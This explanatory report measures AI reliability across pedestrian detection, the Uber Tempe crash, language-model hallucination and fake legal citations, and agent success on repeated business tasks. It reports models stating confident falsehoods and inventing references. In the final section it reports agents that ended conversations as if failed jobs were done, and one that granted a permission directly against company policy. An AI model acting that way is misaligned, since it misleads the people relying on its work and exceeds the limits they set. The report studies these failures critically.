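The first figure is from *Pedestrian Detection aided by Deep Learning Semantic Tasks* (2014) and the last two are from *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018). On the original labels, the miss rate halved about every 28 months, so it fell by roughly a factor of three (half a nine) in four years. *SADet* (2020) reports a miss rate of 3.8%, and *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) describes the benchmark as close to saturated.

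The corrected labels and the February 2016 results come from *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016), which also measured how well people do the same task. Experts saw the test images in random order, without the neighbouring frames, so they had no more information than most detectors. When set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors of 2015 made ten times as many errors as the experts. The best miss rate on the original labels fell by about two thirds between 2015 and 2018, but miss rate is a different measure, so the drop doesn't show how much of the gap has closed.

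Zhang's team also sorted into groups 148 cases in which a leading detector missed a person. Small and partly hidden people were the main difficulty. The detector missed small people because they covered too few pixels, not because of blur or poor contrast. It also struggled with cyclists and people seen from the side, perhaps because the training images contained few of them.

### Distance, obstructions and weather

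The headline miss rates leave out the hardest cases:

| Benchmark | Easier cases | Miss rate | Harder cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | at least 80 pixels tall | 1.9% | far away | 41.9% |
| Caltech | "reasonable" | 4.8% | heavily hidden | 47.4% |
| CityPersons | at least 65% visible | 8.8% | less than 65% visible | 46.6% |

Each row describes a single detector. The rows come from *Too Far to See?* (2017), *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025). The detector in the second row missed 59.3% of all pedestrians in the Caltech dataset, including the tiny and hidden ones.

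*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors more often miss people whose legs are together, a stance typical of someone waiting at a crossing.

Newer tests combine cameras with lidar. The most used is nuScenes, which has 1,000 driving scenes and about 1.4 million labelled boxes. According to *CoreNet* (2025), nuScenes matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, and averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an AP of 93.4% for pedestrians, 90.1% for cars, 82.9% for bicycles and only 32.8% for construction vehicles. The mean over ten classes is 74.9%.

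Bad conditions lower these scores. *DepthFusion* (2025) compares systems on a version of nuScenes corrupted by bad weather, sensor faults, motion and misaligned sensors. Three camera-and-lidar systems each lost 7 to 8 points of mAP on average. That average includes both mild and severe problems, so the loss in heavy rain alone could be much larger.

### From missed images to missed people

A car gets many chances to detect each person. At 45 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop, so it must start braking 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit someone. If the person comes into view 5.6 seconds ahead, the car has 4.2 seconds to detect them, or 42 images at ten images a second.

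Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. A real system may wait for several detections, because single ones are often false alarms. Even if it needs five detections in ten images, it would miss the pedestrian only about three times in a million.

But the causes of a miss usually last longer than a tenth of a second. One way to model this is to give every miss a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that the chance of n misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Alternatively, the detector might never see 1% of people and miss the rest independently, 4% of the time. The average miss rate per image is 5% in all three cases:

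| Images in a row | Independent misses | Each miss 90% likely to repeat | 1% of people never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 10⁻¹³ | 1.9% | 1% |
| 30 | 10⁻³⁹ | 0.24% | 1% |

The same 1.3 nines per image can therefore mean 13 nines per person after ten images, or only two nines. Tracking software carries a person's position forward from image to image, so it can bridge short gaps in detection, but it can't help if the detector never finds the person.

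The test results suggest that many misses persist. Distance is the least worrying cause, because people look larger as the car approaches. Someone behind a parked van stays hidden until they step out, when there may be too little time to brake. Clothing and posture can stay the same throughout the encounter, so misses they cause may persist too.

### Two perception systems instead of one

Adding a second sensor system also reduces misses if the two systems fail independently. Mobileye, a driving technology company, bases its safety case on this idea.

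Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, starts from the human crash rate. As ITS International reports, he assumes one crash per 500,000 miles, with the driver at fault in half of them, and an average speed of 20 mph. That gives one at-fault crash every 50,000 hours. A fleet of 50,000 cars with the same rate would cause a crash every hour, so he wants perception to be 1,000 times better, with one failure in 50 million hours. (The estimate is rough: Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* also arrives at 50,000 hours, but by counting all injury crashes and assuming 10 mph.)

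Demonstrating that target directly would take 150 million failure-free hours, by the rule of three. Mobileye instead builds one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, if each fails less than once in 30,000 hours, both should fail together no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about 900 million. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that validating each system takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensors first.

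The MacSurfer article expresses doubt that the two systems fail independently. A column reposted by Smartlab News raises the same objection and adds that both systems feed a single planner, the software that decides how to drive. Bad weather is one shared cause of failure, since snow, rain and fog can degrade camera images and lidar readings together (*SARFusion*, 2026).

If even 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in 3 million hours, 300 times as often as the multiplication predicts. For joint failures to occur only once in 50 million hours, fewer than one failure in about 1,700 could be shared. Showing this by counting failures would take about 5,000 camera failures, none of which coincided with a radar and lidar failure. At one camera failure per 30,000 hours, that is 150 million hours of driving, and the design was meant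 to avoid such long tests. Two different systems may still be much safer than one, but the short test doesn't show how much safer.

According to the Smartlab column, Shashua described the combination of the two systems as an "OR gate", meaning that a detection by either system is enough. This reduces misses, but it adds the two systems' false alarms together.

### Braking tests by day and night

Many ordinary cars now have automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Tests of these systems measure the whole process from detection to stopping. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA drove four cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. At night the cars used low-beam headlights on an unlit track. The table shows how many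 of five runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Day | Night | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs, so the improvement is large. But avoiding the dummy in 12 out of 20 runs is only 0.4 nines of reliability. Even for the Camry, which avoided the dummy in all 20 of its runs (including five by day with the dummy in high-visibility clothing), the results show only that the failure rate in this test is probably below about 14%.

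In the daytime test, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. After each warning, the test driver lifted off the accelerator and the electric motor slowed the car. The car missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and hit it at about 16 mph in the other two.

In night runs, the Honda failed to react to the dummy in ordinary clothes two times out of five. When the dummy wore reflective clothing, which road workers wear so that drivers will see them, the car failed all five times, without a warning or any braking. If the chance of failure were still 40%, five failures in a row would happen only 1% of the time, which suggests that the car repeatedly misses a dummy dressed this way.

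The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested automatic braking for pedestrians in 23 vehicles at night in 2022. Carrier Management (2022) reported that four earned the top rating and more than half earned the "basic" rating or no credit. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reported that, at 37 mph, none of the vehicles with the second-best rating avoided a pedestrian dummy walking along the road.

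Crash records show a similar difference between day and night. The Detroit Bureau reports that vehicles with the technology had 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians. But MotorBiscuit reports that an IIHS analysis of about 1,500 crashes found no significant benefit in poorly lit places at night, or at 50 mph and above. AAA notes that about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night.

### The death in Tempe

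On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its summary, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, states that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The full report by the NTSB gives the sequence:

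| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted position or path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown | stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

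Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing the road. IEEE Spectrum reports that the software could not label anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's slightly different account, it did not assign such pedestrians a destination, but it could predict a crossing if it kept the "pedestrian" label long enough.

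Radar and lidar had both detected her, and the system reported no sensor faults. The failure came from the labels and from the software that used them to predict movement, so more sensors or more images would not have fixed it.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph.

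The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The car needed 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and would have had about 80.

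## False statements by language models in summaries, legal research and citations

Language models often state falsehoods as fluently as they state facts. Researchers call this hallucination, a word they also use for sentences that speech recognisers add during silence. Published rates for language models range from below 1% to 75%, largely because researchers count different things.

An unsupported statement has no basis in the document that the user supplied, while a false statement is factually wrong. An invented reference names a court case, article or book that doesn't exist. These faults overlap only partly. If a hospital letter gives the wrong date for an operation, a summary that repeats the date makes a false statement that the letter supports. The summary might also add that aspirin thins the blood, which is true but unsupported if the letter doesn't mention it.

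The error rate depends just as much on the denominator. In a hypothetical example, a model uses files supplied by users to write 100 reports, each with 20 claims and 5 references. Checkers find that the files don't support 40 of the claims. Of these, 25 are true and 15 are false. Another 5 claims are false because they repeat mistakes from the files, for a total of 20. Ten references don't exist. Some reports contain several faults, so only 16 reports contain an unsupported claim, 12 contain a false claim and 4 contain an invented reference.

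| Fault | Share of claims or references | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported by the file | 2% | 16% |
| False about the world | 1% | 12% |
| Reference doesn't exist | 2% | 4% |

The same 100 reports give rates from 1% to 16%, or from 2 nines down to 0.8.

### Summaries

Vectara, a company that sells software for searching business documents, has run a well-known test of how faithfully language models summarise documents since 2023. Each model summarises the same documents and should use only the information in them. A separate model, HHEM, then compares each summary with its document, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check.

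The original test used short documents, and by 2025 the best models failed on only about 1% of them. Late that year Vectara introduced a new set, which it describes as larger and significantly more challenging. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a software site's copy of the leaderboard from May, shows several well-known models at around one nine:

| Model | Summaries with unsupported content |
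|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

The most capable of the three Claude models did slightly worse than the smallest. This may be partly because a model that writes longer, more detailed summaries has more chances to add something that is not in the source.

Vectara's rate of 10% per summary looks worse than it is when compared with rates per sentence. If a summary has ten sentences and the errors are independent, 10% per summary is about 1% per sentence. Asgari's rate for AI-written clinical notes is 1.47% per sentence, so if those errors are also independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain invented text. The two rates may therefore reflect a similar level of reliability, even though Vectara's is about seven times higher.

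The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of faulty summaries and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. A model that never added anything would appear to have a 5% hallucination rate, and one with a true rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 6.7%. Tamber's team cite the limits of current detection methods as one reason for developing a second approach. Better detectors would not settle every case, because readers disagree about some additions and welcome others, such as obvious inferences or common knowledge.

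### Questions of fact

When there is no source document, a model's statements are checked against facts about the world. OpenAI's SimpleQA test does this with short factual questions that have a single right answer. The model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer, so the error rate changes greatly depending on whether the denominator includes the questions it declined. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the figures in the first three rows below for two of the company's small models, and the other rows are calculated from them.

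| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. SimpleQA has also become too easy for some systems. OpenAI notes that some models score almost 100%, presumably with the help of web search.

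AA-Omniscience, a harder benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, has about 6,000 expert-level questions in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. Models gain a point for each correct answer, lose one for each wrong answer and get nothing for declining to answer, and the main score is scaled to run from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score slightly above zero. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

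A revised version in October removed the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models score almost the same on the public and private questions, so memorising the public ones doesn't seem to have helped them.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Combining the published figures gives each model's approximate split:

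| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it gives a false answer to about one question in five. Fable is the better model if the harm from a false answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one, and Carbon is better if the harm is greater than that.

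Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is no higher than the third-place score, so it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to between 2% and 4% of all the questions, which is 1.4 to 1.7 nines against false answers. In September a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a hallucination rate of 1%, which means it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. It therefore rarely gave false answers, but it wasn't necessarily useful.

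These questions are deliberately difficult, so none of the figures applies to everyday questions. The figures show how differently models behave near the limits of their knowledge. For example, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* notes that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals but also gave more wrong answers and less often said that it did not know.

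### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the most discussed explanation of these errors. It combines a mathematical argument about how models learn from text with a less formal argument about how developers test them.

The mathematical part compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are true and the rest are random falsehoods. A language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. The researchers count a statement as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They then prove that

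rate of false output ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. δ is usually small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudges 10% of the birthday statements in the quiz must therefore give a false date in at least about 20% of the birthday statements it writes itself.

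The size of the quiz error depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can learn a birthday only from text that states it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions. This prediction uses an old statistical result that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one not yet seen. Hutter's memorising learner makes mistakes for the same reason.

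A model can avoid giving a false answer by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach this because models score lower on most tests when they decline to answer than when they guess. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

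Their remedy is to keep the existing tests but state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

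The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each mistake, so it discourages only answers that are more likely wrong than right. A test that rewarded only answers with at least 99.9% confidence would have to deduct 999 points for each mistake.

The proof shows how a test-taker should act to maximise its score, but not that leaderboards caused real models to guess, since developers choose their own training rewards and users may also prefer a confident answer. The SimpleQA figures suggest that some guessing is avoidable. OpenAI's newer small model declined half of the questions, and its accuracy was only two points lower than the older one's.

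*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on school maths problems, medical exam questions and GPQA questions, with "I don't know" as an option. In some runs, the prompt warned that a wrong answer would lose 100 points, so answering was worthwhile only with more than 99% confidence. The models still almost never declined to answer. This suggests that adding penalty warnings to existing benchmarks will change little until developers also change the training.

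Rewarding models for admitting uncertainty during training seems to reduce wrong answers, at least on a small scale. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Researchers also disagree about whether to announce the penalty. Kalai's team wants it stated in the instructions, because a hidden penalty leaves developers arguing over how cautious a model ought to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%. It leaves the penalty out of the instructions, so it measures how cautious each product is as customers receive it. With the same four-point penalty on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 40 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −20.

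*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, does not account for what statements mean. It defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, but it does not specify who decides which statements are valid.

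### Legal research tools

Lawyers need true statements and real sources, and legal publishers sell AI tools that they promise will provide both. Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three of these products with just over 200 questions.

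Some of the questions were general research or bar exam questions. Others depended on a particular state or a recent change in the law, asked for a simple fact about a case, or contained a false premise, such as a request to explain why a judge had dissented when she hadn't. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that the source it cited did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also gives a range of 17% to 33%.

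The 17% rate comes from about 200 questions, so the true rate for questions like these could be anywhere from 12% to 22%. The mix of questions adds more uncertainty than the sample size. Lawyers probably ask fewer trick questions than the researchers did, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

The vendors raised other objections. Thomson Reuters, which owns both Westlaw and Practical Law, complained that the researchers had first tested Practical Law on case-law research, which it wasn't designed for. The company then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. It also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, which would still be only one nine. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations, not every sentence of an answer. A working link shows that the cited case exists, but the tool can still misdescribe it.

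The Stanford figures describe products from 2024, and newer legal tests measure different things. Artificial Analysis runs a test with 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey and gives a document no credit if it contains a material hallucination. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Harvey's own test of AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a later court had set aside. A brief can have any of these faults even if its citations are real.

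### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against the airline Avianca and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the judge asked for copies, they handed in opinions that ChatGPT had written. He fined them and their firm $5,000.

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The database held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

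The 2,334 cases include only those in which somebody got caught and the court said so, as UNC Law Library points out, so they don't show what share of filings prepared with AI had the problem. If people prepared a million such filings, the cases would be 0.23% of them, and if they prepared ten million, 0.023%. If judges and opponents noticed only one bad filing in ten, both rates would be ten times higher.

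Even the number of reported cases is uncertain. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 US cases. A few days later, the legal database Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions, and Westlaw to 797.

The missing denominator also prevents comparisons of error rates between groups. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reports that 64% of his British entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. He warns that this doesn't establish which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more often, or judges may check their filings more closely. His entries also include suspected and disputed cases.

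Trends are easier to measure than rates, but they also have problems. Robert reports that the database contains 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The quarterly figures imply that courts had issued roughly 1,630 of the decisions by 17 May, but the database listed only 1,455 on that date, so about 175 must have been added later. If the same happens again, the counts for the latest quarters will rise. Better models could also misread real cases instead of citing nonexistent ones, and courts notice misreadings less easily.

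### Invented references in research papers

Anyone can calculate the rate of false citations in research papers by counting the papers and checking their reference lists. The rate depends greatly on whether a person checked the model's output before publication. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short papers with references and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist.

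Published papers contain far fewer invented references. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Its software flagged references that it couldn't find online, and people then checked them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that these checks found 100 invented references in 53 papers, and that three to five reviewers had approved each of those papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and their workshops, matching the title of each reference against databases and searching by hand for those without a match.

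| Papers | With an invented reference | Share | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 53 of 4,841 | 1.1% | 2.0 |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | about 300 of 17,842 | 1.7% | 1.8 |

If the average NeurIPS paper has about 50 references, the 100 invented ones are 0.04% of the total, which is a reliability of 3.4 nines per reference. The difference between 18% and 0.04% is a poor measure of how much models have improved, because most researchers take most of their references from papers they know, and many check the others.

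Both audits probably understate the problem, since they count only references that people could show to be invented. Some references are hard to classify because they mix real and false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes one with a real title and the right conference but an entirely wrong list of authors, all of them well-known scholars in the field. A careless human could make some of these errors too, but the 30 that the researchers verified appeared only in the most recent papers, which suggests that AI caused them.

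The number of references verified as invented in the proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Invented references also cluster, because an author who leaves one in a paper has often not checked the rest. The 30 references came from only 14 papers, and one paper contained seven.

### What retrieval and checking change

Magesh and colleagues put the same legal questions to GPT-4 without a search tool, and it hallucinated on 43% of them. The retrieval products did clearly better, at 17% to 33%, but that is a gain of only 0.1 to 0.4 nines. The products also differed from plain GPT-4 in their instructions and possibly in the underlying model, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference.

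A model that uses search can still retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one. Kalai and colleagues write that a model trained to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't prevent reasoning mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

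Checking an answer after the model has written it can remove some kinds of error entirely. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation whose free software compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags those it can't find. How much this would help depends on what is wrong. The company LawDistrict classified 3,609 AI errors in court filings, as Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports:

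| Error | Share | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 53% | looking up the citation |
| Real case, wrongly described | 26% | reading the case |
| Quotation that isn't in the opinion | 20% | searching the text of the opinion |

If everyone looked up every citation and corrected the errors they found, 47% of these errors would remain, a gain of only 0.3 nines. Searching for the quotations as well would reduce that to about 27%. The true remaining share is probably larger, because courts are less likely to have noticed wrongly described cases.

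Checking a citation in a legal database can also fail if the database contains fake cases. When the judge in the Avianca case attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis imported its full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days.

Automatic checks raise false alarms too, because invented references are rare and real ones often contain typing errors or come from obscure sources. In the computing-education audit, researchers examined 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm that 30, about one in 15, were invented.

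## Success rates of agents that repeat the same task

A person can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but an AI agent acts immediately, for example by issuing a refund or cancelling a booking. A company with thousands of similar requests needs the agent to handle every one correctly, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will. Researchers therefore run an agent on the same task many times from the same starting point and count the successes.

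### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers call the average share of single attempts that succeed pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is 99.9997%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 17%. That is 5.6 nines for pass@8 and less than a tenth of a nine for pass^8. Pass@k is useful when somebody can recognise a correct result and discard the rest, as with a mathematical proof that software can check. Pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts, such as serving customers.

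In practice nobody knows p. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure.

This estimate can be far off when there are few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, its true pass^8 would be 17%. A simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, also gives 17% here but is too high on average. The table shows both estimates for an agent whose true success rate is 80%.

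| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimate from groups | Estimate from (c/n)⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| Average | | 17% | 29% |

Counting groups gives the right answer on average because occasional perfect scores offset the many estimates near zero. These errors largely cancel across a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so the method works well there, but it works badly for a single task.

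### Business tasks, twenty times each

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, covers fictional businesses in online retail, hotel bookings and car insurance, plus the internal support desks of a fictional bank and a fictional consulting firm. In each run, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written company policy, and looks up records and changes them with software tools. A program then compares the final database with the one correct result, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message.

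| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks always passed | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

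The pass^20 column mixes two methods. Li and colleagues say they used the simpler estimate, which gives a task partial credit even if the agent failed some of its runs. But Claude Opus 5's figure is exactly 241 out of 507, the share of tasks it passed on every run. By this stricter method, GPT-6 Astra's pass^20 is 45.6% and Kimi-K3's is 13.4%.

Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on almost half of the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only 0.03% of them, so much of its failure comes from particular tasks and not from chance. About 62% of its failed runs were on the 106 tasks it never passed. That share is 70% for GPT-6 Astra but only 14% for Kimi-K3, which can do nearly all of the tasks but can rarely do the same one 20 times in a row.

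Faulty tasks can't explain most of this pattern, although they produced the same one in τ-bench, an older customer-service benchmark. Kimi-K3 failed every run on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least one run on 75 or more of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed.

Failures confined to particular tasks are easier to manage, because a company could give the agent only the kinds of request it always handles correctly and send the rest to a person. But 20 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate on that task is probably below 14%. An agent that fails 5% of the time on a task would still complete all 20 runs correctly 36% of the time.

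Retrying is a poor way to fix the scattered failures, because the agent often gives no sign that anything went wrong. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation as if the job were done. In 43%, it made an unwanted change, such as creating a duplicate record. The benchmark starts each run with a fresh copy of the database, but in real use a second attempt would start with the database as the first attempt left it.

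On average, 80% of each model's failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. That figure may overstate the role of tools, because a failure that fit several categories always went into this one. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an administration program asked for permission to make changes. The policy required a new access request, but the agent tried to grant the permission directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, and the agent never recovered.

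Li and colleagues rebuilt the tasks from confidential business cases and left out any with more than one defensible outcome, so the tasks are not a random sample of office work. The simulated users stay cooperative and never change their minds, which probably makes the work easier than real customer service. But they sometimes invent facts. An automatic check flagged 6.3% of their follow-up messages for this, although two human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags in a sample. In 477 of the tasks, the score doesn't depend on what the agent tells the user, so an agent that refunds the right amount but reports the wrong one still passes.

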